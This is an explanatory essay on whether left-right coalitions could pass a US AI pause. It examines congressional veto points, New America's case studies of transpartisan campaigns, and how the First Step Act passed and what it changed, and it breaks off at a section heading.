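# Left-right coalitions as an alternative to a party home for AI pause demands

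## What is a left-right coalition, and what is it an alternative to?

A left-right coalition is an alliance of people from the ideological wings of both US parties who want the same policy for different reasons. The think tank New America, which studied several of these alliances in the 2010s, calls them "transpartisan". Its researcher Heather Hurlburt described that word as "wincingly awkward" in a piece excerpted by New America (2017). These coalitions tend to form around causes that neither Democrats nor Republicans have taken up as a party. The First Step Act of 2018, a federal law on prisons and sentencing, is a well-known product of such a coalition.

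Another such alliance formed in 2025 and 2026 over artificial intelligence. Some of its members want an AI pause, meaning a binding halt, for a time or until conditions are met, to the development of more powerful AI systems. Neither party has adopted that demand, so its supporters need to know whether a left-right coalition can pass a law that large or whether such coalitions only ever win modest ones.

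### Two ways for the parties to agree

The more familiar kind of cooperation is centrist bipartisanship, in which moderates or party leaders work out a compromise. According to Hurlburt and Polimedio's *Can Transpartisan Coalitions Overcome Polarization?* (2016), advocates used to pay for research, win over established institutions, and use the credibility this gave them to gather centrists in Congress. The method suited an era when each party held a wide mix of views, as both did when Congress passed the civil-rights laws of the 1960s and the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. Once the parties had sorted themselves by ideology, legislators who compromised risked losing their seats.

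A left-right coalition starts with the left and right wings of politics, and centrist politicians are often the last to support its policy. Each wing arrives at the policy from its own principles, without having to compromise them. David Dagan, who studied the politics of prison reform at Johns Hopkins University, described this in New America's *Tough on Criminal Justice Reform* (2015) as "true believers on each side reaching similar conclusions".

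Starting a coalition from the political edges matters because legislators and voters judge a proposal partly by who endorses it. In Hurlburt and Polimedio's example, liberals see a school reform as liberal when a labour union backs it, and conservatives see it as conservative when a Fox News host praises it. A member of Congress can then vote for the bill without having to defend a half-measure back home. Grover Norquist, the anti-tax campaigner, went further in New America's *How Conservatives and Progressives Will Work Together Next Year* and more or less equated bipartisan compromise with gridlock. That is too strong, since centrists struck deals on schools and on the federal budget in 2015. Hurlburt and Polimedio acknowledge these deals but regard both as truces rather than progress.

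Convergence also has a drawback, because two wings with different reasons agree only where those reasons overlap. A conservative who wants to spend less on prisons and a progressive who wants fewer people in them can both vote for shorter sentences, but they will probably disagree about what to do with the money saved. A bill from such a coalition can therefore be small in scope even if it hasn't been watered down.

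Where an idea comes from is also a separate question from who votes for it. Nearly every bill needs some moderates to pass, and a lopsided final vote is poor evidence of which kind of cooperation produced it.

### What a party home offers

A left-right coalition has to do without a party home. A cause has a party home when a party adopts it as its own and puts it on the agenda when in power. The majority party supplies every committee chair and, in the House, largely decides which bills reach a vote. Most of its members will back a party bill without having to be won over one at a time, and the party's donors help elect people who will vote for it. The cause also gets a place in the party's plan for governing. Health care, for example, has a home in the Democratic Party. *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) reported that Schumer, whom Senate Democrats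 re-elected as their leader on December 1, 2026, had offered colleagues a plan for the first 100 days of their new majority that included health care and tariffs.

The AI pause had no party home in 2025 and 2026. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) summarised the Republican line as laissez-faire, with the aim of beating China. When AI executives asked for government oversight in September 2026, Vice President JD Vance suggested that the requests felt like a "Trojan horse" (Stokel-Walker, *Where the candidates stand on AI*, 2026). He worries that large companies want rules that shut out smaller competitors. Some on the right dissent, including activists with Tea Party ties whose protests Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) described, but those protests are about data centres.

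Democrats in Congress are much warier of AI than Republicans, but they still did not adopt the demand for a pause. For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical. Mathur says the sorting was subjective. When she asked members to check their labels, anxious Democratic press staff began to call, and about a dozen Democrats moved out of the "critical" column. Mathur cites the AI industry's campaign money as one reason for this unease, and the fear of falling behind China, which some Democrats share with Republicans, as another.

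The most direct evidence comes from August 2026, when Otterbein and Thompson (2026), in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*, asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent. Sanders had called on AI companies to stop building machines that humans cannot control. None of the candidates embraced the idea, and about half did not reply, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to arguing with it when he said, "A pause is fine — but then what?" Almost nobody attacked the proposal either, so this looks more like avoidance than rejection, though avoidance is about as harmful to a cause that needs agenda time.

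The Democratic Party may well become a home for AI regulation. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reported plans for a wave of legislation on AI and data centres from January 2027. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts argues that the party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver guardrails. But guardrails let companies keep building more powerful systems under supervision, while a pause would stop them. A moratorium on data centres, which candidates of both parties backed in the 2026 midterms, differs from both because it restricts construction but doesn't limit what a company may train in the data centres it already has.

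### How a bill becomes law, and where it can stop

A veto point is a stage at which a person or group can stop a bill. Congress has many, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes them in order.

After a member introduces a bill, it goes to a committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, so the chair picks the few that will get a hearing or a markup. At a markup, members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A chair who dislikes a bill can decline to schedule either one.

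In the House, the Speaker and the other majority leaders then decide whether the bill reaches the floor, and by which route. Most bills that get there go under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments. Passage needs two thirds of those voting, or 290 members if all 435 take part. The procedure suits a left-right coalition in some ways, because it rewards broad support and does not require a committee vote first. But no member has a right to use it, a point that the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules in the House* (2025) lists first among the procedure's features. The Speaker decides whom to recognise. The other main route is a special rule, a resolution that sets the terms of debate for one bill. It needs only a simple majority, but it comes from the Rules Committee, where the majority party outnumbers the minority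 nine to four.

The Senate is slower. Its majority leader normally moves to take up a bill, and senators can filibuster both that motion and the bill itself by refusing to end debate. Ending debate, called cloture, takes 60 votes, so 41 of the 100 senators can keep most bills from a final vote, although passing a bill takes only a simple majority. Even a bill with 60 supporters uses up days of floor time that the majority leader also needs for party bills. Senators can skip these steps by unanimous consent, but a single objection blocks that.

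Both chambers must pass identical text within the same two-year Congress. The president then has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, and attempts rarely succeed, so Congress usually adjusts a bill to the president's position well before finishing it.

In late 2026, the path looks narrow. The incoming Democratic majority in the Senate is four votes short of 60, by Mesa's count, and therefore eleven short of the 67 needed to override a veto if every senator votes. Donald Trump holds the veto until January 2029. Senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Republican, want to let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority while keeping the 60-vote threshold for others. Their plan itself needs 67 votes, and it would not change the president's veto power.

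Budget reconciliation is a well-used way round the filibuster that lets the Senate pass certain fiscal bills after at most 20 hours of debate, without needing 60 votes. Congress first adopts a budget resolution that instructs named committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit, and the committees write the bill to match. Presidents have signed 24 such bills into law since 1980, including the tax laws of 2017 and 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026).

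An AI pause would fit badly into a reconciliation bill. The Byrd rule, a set of six tests for what such a bill may contain, excludes any provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, and an order to stop training AI models changes neither. It also excludes provisions whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. Supporters could try a tax on very large training runs, but opponents would reply that its purpose was to stop the runs and that the revenue was incidental. They would have a point, since a tax heavy enough to halt training would raise very little money. Waiving the Byrd rule takes 60 Senate votes, the same number needed to end a filibuster.

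### What counts as a major reform

A bill can get past all these people without changing much. A major reform is a law that moves policy far, places a real burden on an organised interest, is binding, and lasts.

How far a law moves policy should be measured by comparing the number of people, records, products or dollars it affects with the number it could have affected. A sentencing law that shortens terms for one prisoner in fifty does less than one that shortens them for half, regardless of what politicians say when it is signed.

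An organised interest is an industry, agency or union with the money and staff to fight a bill. Such groups have little reason to resist a law that does not harm them, so its passage is weak evidence that a coalition can overcome opposition.

To be binding and lasting, the law has to create duties that someone can enforce, and it must not lapse early. Many laws carry a sunset, a date on which they expire unless Congress renews them. Others lose their effect without one. The left-right campaign against Pentagon spending that Hurlburt and Polimedio studied helped bring four years of falling budgets, but defence hawks in both parties then restored much of the money through off-budget funds.

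An AI pause would require a very large change in federal law. The law does not currently limit how powerful an AI system a company may build, and the outgoing Republican-led Congress declined to pass restrictions, as AsiaOne reported. A pause would set a limit at or near the level of the strongest existing systems and make every project beyond it illegal.

The costs of a pause would fall on some of the richest companies in the world, along with the firms that sell them chips and build their data centres. Even after the Democratic wins, analysts expected AI capital spending to stay robust in 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Companies are spending much of that money in the hope of building more powerful models, which a pause would delay or prevent. The industry had organised well before anyone in Congress proposed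 a pause, and it has fought far milder demands. By November 2025 its political fund, Leading the Future, had singled out Alex Bores, a New York legislator, over a bill requiring AI safety standards, as Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* recounted.

Making a pause binding and lasting may be the hardest part. It would have to cover every developer able to build such systems, with inspectors to check compliance and penalties large enough to deter violations. A pause for a fixed period would expire unless supporters got an extension past every veto point again. A pause that runs until certain conditions are met avoids that problem, but someone has to decide when they are met, and a president who dislikes the law could appoint someone lenient to do so.

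Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes Sanders's September 2026 proposal, which combines a pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that would outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks). The proposal would also direct the government to work with foreign governments on preventing superintelligence. If that work led to a treaty, ratifying it would require the support of two thirds of the senators voting, the same share needed to override a veto.

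## Under what conditions have left-right coalitions worked?

Most of the research on this question comes from New America, which published four case studies in 2015 and 2016 and then a synthesis of them by Hurlburt and Polimedio. The study of prison and sentencing reform, the movement behind the later First Step Act, describes a success. The other three, on military spending, school standards and climate change, describe coalitions that did less well. This section covers those three at some length because it is easier to see what a coalition needs when something is missing.

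### The Pentagon budget campaign

US military spending nearly doubled in the ten years after September 11, 2001, with steady support from both parties. The 2010 election weakened that support. More than a third of the Republicans in the new House claimed a tie to the Tea Party, a movement against government spending and debt, and many of them were willing to cut military spending too. *The Sequester, the Pentagon, and the Little Campaign That Could* (Bennett, 2015) describes how the Colombe Foundation, a small progressive funder, saw a chance to connect them with left-wing Democrats who had wanted such cuts for decades.

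In 2010 a task force commissioned by members of both parties, including the liberal Democrat Barney Frank and the libertarian Republican Ron Paul, had already listed nearly a trillion dollars of possible military cuts over a decade. In August 2011 President Obama signed the Budget Control Act, which threatened automatic cuts, known as the sequester, unless a committee of twelve members of Congress found another way to shrink the deficit. The committee failed to do so. The Congressional Budget Office put the Pentagon's share of the law's reductions at $492 billion between 2012 and 2021.

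The campaign then worked mainly to stop Congress from undoing the cuts. In January 2012, conservatives, libertarians and progressives met in secret on an island off Georgia and agreed on a single aim, a lower total Pentagon budget. They took no joint position on which weapons to cancel or how to use the savings, because they would have disagreed about both. The organisers focused on about 20 House aides from the two wings. They counted votes and reassured nervous members that the military could absorb the loss.

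The campaign's central budget never exceeded $500,000 a year. Defence lobbying exceeded $136 million in 2012 alone, but contractors spent most of their lobbying money competing for particular weapons programmes and had little practice at defending the overall defence budget.

Pentagon spending fell 17 percent, from $691.3 billion in 2010 to $574.2 billion in 2014. Then the Islamic State rose in the Middle East, Russia invaded Ukraine, and Republican strategists began planning to portray Democrats as weak on security in their campaigns. In spring 2015 Republican leaders in Congress increased military spending by 6 percent by adding $38 billion to the account for overseas wars, which the spending caps did not cover.

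It is hard to say how much the coalition contributed to the original fall. Bennett concedes that the coalition was "not directly responsible" and gives more weight to the winding down of the wars, the financial crisis and the arrival of the Tea Party. The dates support this, since congressional leaders and the White House wrote the Budget Control Act, and Obama signed it five months before the island retreat. It is more plausible that the coalition kept the cuts in place for a few years.

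Even the size of the cuts is disputed. Common Dreams' *Pentagon's Phony Budget War* (2014) argued that the Pentagon had seen "few actual reductions". Both descriptions can be defended, because the budget had nearly doubled before it fell 17 percent, and it remained far above where it began. By the standard for a major reform, the campaign helped impose a real cost on a powerful industry, but the result didn't last.

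### The opposition to Common Core

The coalition against the Common Core wanted to end an existing policy, a set of standards for what pupils should know in mathematics and English at each grade. Organisations of state governors and school chiefs developed the standards, centrists in both parties backed them, and the Gates Foundation gave more than $200 million to groups that promoted them. The federal government favoured states that adopted them when it awarded education grants. In 2010, 46 states and the District of Columbia adopted the standards with little public debate.

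*Parallel Play in the Education Sandbox* (McGuinn and Supovitz, 2016) traces the revolt against the Common Core to Tea Party activists and conservative broadcasters, who saw the standards as a federal takeover of schools and nicknamed them "Obamacore". Teachers and left-wing activists came in later with different complaints, about the role of large companies and states' use of the new tests to judge teachers. Jochim and Lavery (2016) found the same sequence among policymakers, with Republicans opposed early and Democrats joining them as states put the standards into practice.

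The revolt against the Common Core won changes in law, but most states kept the standards. Hurlburt and Polimedio count seven state legislatures that overturned or suspended them, and a federal education law of December 2015 barred the federal government from rewarding states for using them. In 2016, 42 states and the District of Columbia were still using the Common Core, and several others had adopted very similar standards under other names.

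Indiana was the first state to officially drop the Common Core standards. A parents' group called Hoosiers Against Common Core campaigned across the state, and the Republican governor, Mike Pence, joined forces with the Democratic head of the state's schools, Glenda Ritz, a former president of a teachers' union. But the repeal law required officials to base the replacement on the Common Core so that Indiana would remain eligible for federal money. Experts who compared the two versions found them extremely similar. "Unfortunately, Indiana still has Common Core," Erin Tuttle, a co-founder of the parents' group, told McGuinn and Supovitz. Pence and Ritz soon resumed fighting over school funding, charter schools and many other issues.

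Oklahoma's 2014 repeal seemed to be heading the same way. Jenni White, who led the campaign there, said left-wing groups never called her, so it is doubtful that Oklahoma had a left-right coalition.

The two sides had no shared idea of what should replace the Common Core. Conservatives in the revolt wanted private-school vouchers and weaker unions, while the unions wanted more school spending and no vouchers. They also did little to bridge the gap. An analysis of Twitter posts about the Common Core found that opponents inside and outside education formed separate communities. McGuinn and Supovitz compare them to small children who play side by side in a sandbox but not with each other. Once a legislature had voted for repeal, education officials had to write new standards, and they stayed close to the Common Core, for which schools had already bought materials and trained teachers.

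McGuinn and Supovitz think the coalition's victories were often more symbolic than substantive. That is fair for the standards but a little harsh on the revolt as a whole, which seriously damaged the tests that came with them. According to Education Next's *The Politics of the Common Core Assessments*, 38 states had left one or both of the groups developing shared tests by early 2016, which wrecked the plan to compare results across states. A state could leave without its conservatives and unions agreeing on anything else. Suburban parents, whom politicians tend to listen to, had also turned against the amount of testing.

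### The evangelical climate campaign

The climate campaign tried to pass a new policy and failed. Environmental groups were preparing for a federal cap-and-trade law, which would limit total carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. They expected Democrats from coal states to defect, so they needed some Republican votes. The groups' funders hoped that evangelical Christians, a core Republican constituency, would make the cause respectable on the right (Bean and Teles 2015, *Spreading the Gospel of Climate Change*). *God and Climate*, also by Bean and Teles, points out that all the major environmental laws of the 1970s had depended on Republican help.

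The foundations funded the Evangelical Environmental Network, a small organisation that had spent several years courting church leaders. In February 2006 it launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative, a public call for action whose signatories included the megachurch pastor Rick Warren and the heads of several Christian colleges. The press covered the launch widely and admiringly.

Leaders of the Christian Right began attacking the initiative before its launch. Richard Cizik, the chief lobbyist of the National Association of Evangelicals and the cause's best-known champion, withdrew his name from the statement. James Dobson, whose radio show reached millions, warned listeners that the issue would split evangelicals and destroy the economy. Cizik stayed in his post until December 2008, when the association forced him out after he said he was open to civil unions.

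Much of the pressure came from outside the churches. Barrett Duke, policy director of the Southern Baptists' political arm, told Bean and Teles that fiscal conservatives were more worried about Cizik's position than religious leaders were. Coal and oil companies stood to lose a lot from a limit on carbon. They and their free-market allies belonged to the same party coalition as the evangelicals, and each partner in such a coalition expects the others to keep their own dissenters quiet.

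None of the megachurch pastors who had signed the statement publicly criticised Dobson. Most had done little more than sign it, and they had limited support for climate action among their own followers. Bean and Teles conclude that the campaign had "convening power", the ability to bring leaders together, but lacked "mobilized power", a base of supporters who want a policy badly enough to fight for it. Jim Ball, who ran the network, thought it would take three to five years to connect a church base to a particular policy fight. Few foundations would pay for that kind of work.

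The House passed the cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009 (Skocpol, 2013, *Naming the Problem*). Eight Republicans voted for it, but seven of them were among the party's most liberal members, so the appeal to religious conservatives does not seem to have changed many votes. The bill died in the Senate in July 2010.

Party pressure may not explain the whole defeat. In *The Gospel of Climate Skepticism*, Veldman (2019) draws on her fieldwork to describe evangelicals' doubt about climate change as part of the social world in which many of them live, rather than simply a side effect of their conservatism. If she is right, the pastors had reason to fear their own congregations as well as Dobson, and the campaign might have failed even without the energy industry's involvement.

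### What the successful coalition had

Hurlburt and Polimedio compared the four cases and listed favourable conditions. In *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration*, Dagan and Teles (2015) arrived at a similar list from prison reform alone.

One condition is that the issue isn't central to what holds either party together. A party will tolerate disagreement about an issue it doesn't need in order to win elections or keep its members united. Republicans, for example, once used fear of crime to win over southern voters, but by the 2000s they controlled most southern states and needed the issue less.

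A coalition's success also depends on whether a powerful group inside a party wants to keep the existing policy. Such a group can threaten politicians who break with it and ask its partners to do the same, as happened to Cizik. Police and prosecutors opposed much of the prison reform agenda, but Republicans did not depend on them as they did on the energy industry or the anti-abortion movement. In the Pentagon case, the defence industry was rich enough to do this but was at first too divided.

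Low or falling salience, meaning how much attention voters and politicians pay to an issue, also helps. When salience is low, politicians can change position without giving opponents an easy way to attack them. Crime became less salient as violent crime fell steeply from the early 1990s and terrorism replaced it after 2001 as the main worry about safety at home. Fear of the Islamic State had the opposite effect on the Pentagon campaign, making military cuts politically dangerous to defend. The revolt against Common Core is an exception, because publicity helped it grow. Low salience probably helps coalitions that need politicians to quietly abandon a popular position more than those that want to make an existing policy unpopular.

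The proposal also has to fit beliefs that both wings already hold. Hurlburt and Polimedio found that nearly all such coalitions appealed to personal liberty, shared moral values or thrift. POGO's *Conservative Report Finds $1.8 Trillion in Pentagon Savings* (2013) describes an appeal to thrift, a report in which a founder of the National Taxpayers Union complained that the Pentagon overpaid even for screws. A Republican who voted for a smaller military budget on those grounds could call it fiscal conservatism, without sounding like a peace activist. A good frame isn't enough by itself, since the climate campaign had a sincere moral case and still lost.

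Advocates who ask a movement to change its mind risk looking like traitors, so they need ideological credibility. The evangelical leader Charles Colson could speak up for prisoners because he was strictly orthodox on abortion and gay rights and had served time in prison himself. This kind of credibility is hard to create for a campaign. Colson had worked with prisoners for decades, and thousands of evangelicals had joined him in visiting prisons, so he already had supporters.

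Finally, funders have to be patient and discreet. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a centrist foundation, paid for conservative advocacy on prisons and for the detailed policy analysis that conservatives lacked, and it let them take the credit. Discretion matters because advocates who openly depend on the other side's money look as if they have been bought. Conservatives in the Pentagon campaign were happy to join an effort that the left had paid for, but they preferred not to appear on its steering committee. Funders also need patience because nobody controls when politicians will become receptive. Prison reformers had worked for years before crime ranked low enough among public worries for politicians to listen.

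### Limiting the state and expanding it

Dagan and Teles did not expect many other causes to repeat the success of prison reform. They advised activists to look for issues that could be presented as criticism of state power or defence of individual liberty, such as surveillance and the militarisation of the police. They thought a left-right coalition was unlikely to work for causes that need more regulation, taxes or spending, and wrote that for those causes "single-party coalitions are the only way forward". Conservatives can help the left restrain the government without giving up their principles, but expanding it conflicts with their belief in free markets and usually meets opposition from an industry that will pay to defend itself.

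An AI pause is on the unfavourable side of this line, so it matters whether the prediction is sound. Environmental politics offers some support for the prediction. Hurlburt and Polimedio report that while cap and trade failed, libertarian conservatives and liberal environmentalists worked together successfully on access to solar power in states such as Georgia and Florida. The environmentalists wanted more competition with electricity monopolies, which conservatives could support as deregulation.

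The rule has exceptions, at least for small sums. The Second Chance Act of 2008, which funded help for people leaving prison, had left-right backing. In 2007 a Republican-controlled Texas legislature put about $240 million into programmes to keep offenders from returning to prison. But both measures fitted conservative aims, and neither imposed costs on an industry.

An older economic theory of unlikely allies deals directly with regulation. In 1983 Bruce Yandle pointed out that bans on Sunday alcohol sales had two kinds of supporter. Baptists wanted the bans for moral reasons and argued for them publicly, while bootleggers profited because legal sellers had to close for the day. Such allies need not come from opposite wings of politics or even speak to each other, so Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory isn't specifically about left-right coalitions. But it suggests that regulation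 has better prospects when some business stands to profit from it.

Vice President Vance voiced this kind of suspicion in his "Trojan horse" remark about AI companies. A pause would benefit the largest companies less than safety rules would, because it would stop their own next models too. Companies that had fallen behind might find a pause more attractive.

Hurlburt and Polimedio's other main finding is that the coalitions they studied had "more power to disrupt than to construct alternative policies". People who dislike a policy for different reasons can all vote against it, but they have to settle their differences before writing a replacement. The Pentagon campaign avoided this problem by asking only for a lower number. The rules of Congress also favor disruption, since stopping a bill takes fewer votes than passing one.

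Congress would have to create a new policy to impose a pause, since it has no existing policy to repeal, even though the purpose is to make companies stop doing something. Supporters would have to agree on the limit and how to enforce it, and a coalition united mainly by dislike of AI companies could easily split over either.

### How far to trust four cases

New America chose the cases, and there are only four. Its researchers also interviewed more than a dozen practitioners and looked at other campaigns, most of which fell short of their promise. Only prison reform produced broad change, and it met every condition on the list. With only one such success, nobody can tell which conditions were necessary and which just happened to be present.

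The prediction about regulation has a similar weakness. Cap and trade was a large new regulation, and it also threatened an industry with great influence in the Republican Party. Either fact could explain why it failed. Separating the two explanations would require a regulatory proposal that no important partner in either party opposed.

The conditions are also much easier to recognise afterwards. Michael Northrup, a foundation official who worked on the climate effort, told Bean and Teles that funders had believed they could win Republican support between 2004 and 2008. They did not see how important opposition to climate regulation was to the party's coalition until the backlash arrived. The list of conditions may therefore be less helpful for deciding whether to start a campaign than for explaining past failures.

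The researchers had ties to one another and to their subject. Steven Teles co-wrote two of the four studies and sat on the project's steering committee. He and Dagan later expanded their study into a book, *Prison Break* (2016), which develops the argument but isn't independent evidence for it. Hurlburt directed the project, and Bennett interviewed her for his study. She had also co-written the 2010 article that Frank said inspired the Pentagon task force. The Hewlett Foundation funded the research and had earlier helped fund the evangelical climate campaign.

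The conservative Capital Research Center objects on political grounds, noting that New America took more than $170 million in grants between 1999 and 2018, much of it from liberal foundations, and that Lydia Bean ran for the Texas legislature as a Democrat. But the people with these ties mostly criticized left-right campaigns and the foundations behind them, and Bean and Teles were blunt about the funders' mistakes. Their pessimistic findings are more believable because such ties might be expected to bias them in the campaigns' favor, though the findings still rest on a small number of cases.

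The studies' age is a more serious problem. They all appeared before the 2016 election and describe a Republican Party whose main factions were united by faith in unregulated markets. Hurlburt and Polimedio saw both parties beginning to split and expected this to create more openings for left-right coalitions. If Republican voters and politicians have since become more willing to regulate large companies, Dagan and Teles's prediction is the finding most likely to be out of date. The First Step Act of 2018 can be used to test whether the list of conditions applies to a national law. The child online safety bills are a better test of the prediction, because conservatives who support them have to vote for new regulation of some very rich companies.

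## How did the First Step Act pass, and how much did it change?

The First Step Act, which Donald Trump signed on December 21, 2018, shortened some federal sentences and gave federal prisoners new ways to leave prison early. The alliance behind it was much older, and some of its key members came from the right at a time when politicians of both parties were competing to look tough on crime.

### From a prison ministry to Right on Crime

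Charles Colson, the evangelical leader, had been an aide to President Nixon and served seven months in prison after the Watergate scandal. In 1976 he founded Prison Fellowship, a ministry for prisoners. Pat Nolan, who later ran its policy work, had led the Republicans in the California Assembly before he was caught in an FBI sting and spent 25 months in prison.

Dagan and Teles describe how Nolan recruited friends he had made over decades in the conservative movement. Early supporters included Edwin Meese, Ronald Reagan's attorney general, and Grover Norquist, who in 1993 had urged conservatives to campaign on crime now that the Cold War was over. The group started with causes that were hard to oppose, such as a 2003 law against prison rape. For the Second Chance Act of 2008, the left-leaning Open Society Institute managed a coalition of groups from both sides. The coalition never campaigned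 under its own name, so groups could choose which efforts to join.

Texas gave the reformers an example to show other conservatives. Activists at the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had been working with conservative legislators since about 2000. When Republicans took control of the Texas House in 2003, the activists saw an opening, because Republicans, unlike Democrats, could relax punishments without fear of looking soft on crime. In 2005 the Republican speaker told Jerry Madden, the new chairman of the corrections committee, not to build any more prisons. Madden and a Democratic senator, John Whitmire, passed a plan to shorten probation, but Governor Rick Perry vetoed it, citing objections from prosecutors.

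By 2007 Texas prisons were over capacity, and analysts expected another 14,000 prisoners within five years. The state had a budget surplus, so it could have paid for new prisons. Madden and Whitmire passed a revised probation bill and the new spending on treatment and other programmes, and this time Perry agreed.

In 2010 a conservative think tank, the Texas Public Policy Foundation, launched a campaign called Right on Crime to spread the idea. Nolan recruited well-known conservatives to sign its statement of principles. The campaign's Texas origins helped, because the state executes more people than any other and nobody could easily accuse it of being soft on criminals.

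By 2018 the alliance ranged from the industrialist Charles Koch's network to the ACLU. Van Jones, a liberal activist who had hosted a conference on criminal justice reform with Newt Gingrich in 2015, helped lead #cut50, a group that worked with both parties. Hopwood (2019), in *The Effort to Reform the Federal Criminal Justice System*, also credits advocates who had been in prison. One of them, Topeka Sam, argued at a White House meeting for free sanitary products for women prisoners, and the final law required them. Hopwood, a law professor who served ten years for bank robbery, informally advised the White House on reform.

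### How the bill got through Congress

The coalition's first large federal attempt was the Sentencing Reform and Corrections Act of 2015, which would have removed some mandatory minimum sentences and created a few new ones. Senior senators of both parties supported it, but it stalled in the Senate without a final vote. Its prospects looked even worse in 2017, because Trump had campaigned on law and order and chosen Jeff Sessions, a vocal opponent of reform, as attorney general.

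Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and adviser, kept raising the issue inside the White House. His father had been in federal prison. In May 2018 Representatives Doug Collins, a Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, a Democrat, introduced a narrower bill that dealt with prison conditions and programmes but did not change sentences. The House passed it on May 22 by 360 votes to 59.

Many Senate Democrats would not support a bill without sentencing reform. Neither would Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, who had once opposed such reform. Sessions objected to adding it, but the White House sided with Grassley. Hopwood says this was because Grassley had been moving Trump's judicial nominees through the committee and could ask for a favour in return. In November 2018 Grassley introduced a new version with sentencing provisions, and Trump endorsed it.

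Mitch McConnell, the Republican majority leader, still controlled the Senate's schedule. He had said there would be no vote before 2019, when a new Congress would have had to start again. In December he changed his mind under pressure from Trump and inserted the act's text into an unrelated bill about the oceans.

Senators Tom Cotton and John Kennedy, both Republicans, then proposed to bar more prisoners from early release and to make wardens notify victims. Supporters of the bill saw this as an attempt to wreck it, and the Senate rejected the proposal 62 to 37. Ted Cruz, who had also opposed the bill, decided to support it after the Senate accepted his amendment adding to the list of excluded crimes. The Senate passed the bill 87 to 12 on December 18, and the House passed the Senate's version two days later, 358 to 36. All the votes against final passage in both chambers came from Republicans.

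### Trump's endorsement and the price of passage

Trump's endorsement was probably the decisive step. The 2015 bill had support from both wings and from President Barack Obama, who favoured reform, yet McConnell did not bring it to a vote. Three years later McConnell was still majority leader and the coalition was broadly the same, but a Republican president known for harshness on crime wanted a bill. Republican senators could vote for it without worrying that he would attack them. The comparison is imperfect because the 2018 bill left out the 2015 bill's new mandatory minimums and applied most of its shorter sentences only to future cases.

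Other people determined whether Trump would act and what he would sign. Hopwood heard members of Congress from both parties call Kushner the most important person in the fight. Hopwood also thinks the White House would not have reached a compromise with the Senate without the momentum from the early House vote. Grassley did the most to get sentencing reform into the bill.

Hopwood doubts that the left-wing groups' insistence on sentencing reform made much difference. That may understate the influence of Senate Democrats, who also insisted on it. Republicans had 51 seats, so even if united they would have needed nine Democratic votes to end a filibuster. They were not united, so the White House could not bypass Grassley, which made his refusal more powerful.

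The endorsement also shows a limit to what a coalition can do without a party home. This coalition had spent decades winning over activists, donors and state legislators, but its federal bill still depended on one party's leader to persuade that party's Senate leader to act.

Supporters gave up a good deal to pass the bill. The largest concession was on retroactivity, or whether the shorter sentences would apply to people already in prison. In autumn 2018, congressional staff told reform groups that most of the sentencing changes would cover only future cases. Hopwood had argued against this at every meeting he attended, partly because he had friends in prison who would not benefit. He supported the bill anyway because too few legislators would vote for retroactivity.

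Another concession was a list of nearly 70 types of conviction that disqualify a prisoner from the new time credits, including many violent and sexual offences. Hopwood thinks this makes the public less safe, because most of these prisoners will eventually be released and the law gives them less reason to take part in programmes that might stop them from reoffending.

### What the law does

Earned time credits are the Act's main change to prison life. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they successfully participate in approved programmes and activities. *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, explains how the credits work. The first 365 days of credit bring forward the start of supervised release, a period of monitoring in the community after prison. Any further credits move the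 prisoner sooner into a halfway house or home confinement, where the sentence continues. At the basic rate, it takes about three years to earn the first 365 days, so prisoners with short sentences gain much less than those with long ones.

The Federal Bureau of Prisons scores each prisoner's risk of reoffending. Prisoners with medium or high scores can earn credits but generally have to petition the warden to use them. Between February 2023 and February 2025, the Bureau approved 36 of 304 such petitions.

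The Act's main changes to the length of sentences are simpler:

| Rule | Before the Act | Under the Act | Helps people sentenced earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for a major drug offence after one earlier serious conviction | 20 years | 15 years | No |
| Minimum after two or more earlier serious convictions | Life | 25 years | No |
| Extra mandatory time for repeated gun offences | Could apply to several charges in a first case | Requires an earlier gun conviction | No |
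| Safety valve | At most 1 criminal history point | Up to 4 points, with exceptions | No |
| Lower crack cocaine penalties from a 2010 law | New cases only | Older cases too, if a judge agrees | Yes |
| Time off for good behaviour | 47 days a year | 54 days a year | Yes |

The safety valve lets a judge go below a mandatory minimum for certain drug defendants, and criminal history points measure how serious a defendant's record is. Raising the limit on points therefore lets judges be more lenient with defendants who have modest criminal records.

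Until 2010, it took 100 times as much powder cocaine as crack to trigger the same minimum sentence. Congress cut the ratio to 18 to 1 that year but did nothing for people already serving sentences under the old ratio. The First Step Act's crack provision let them ask a judge for a reduction.

### How many people it reached

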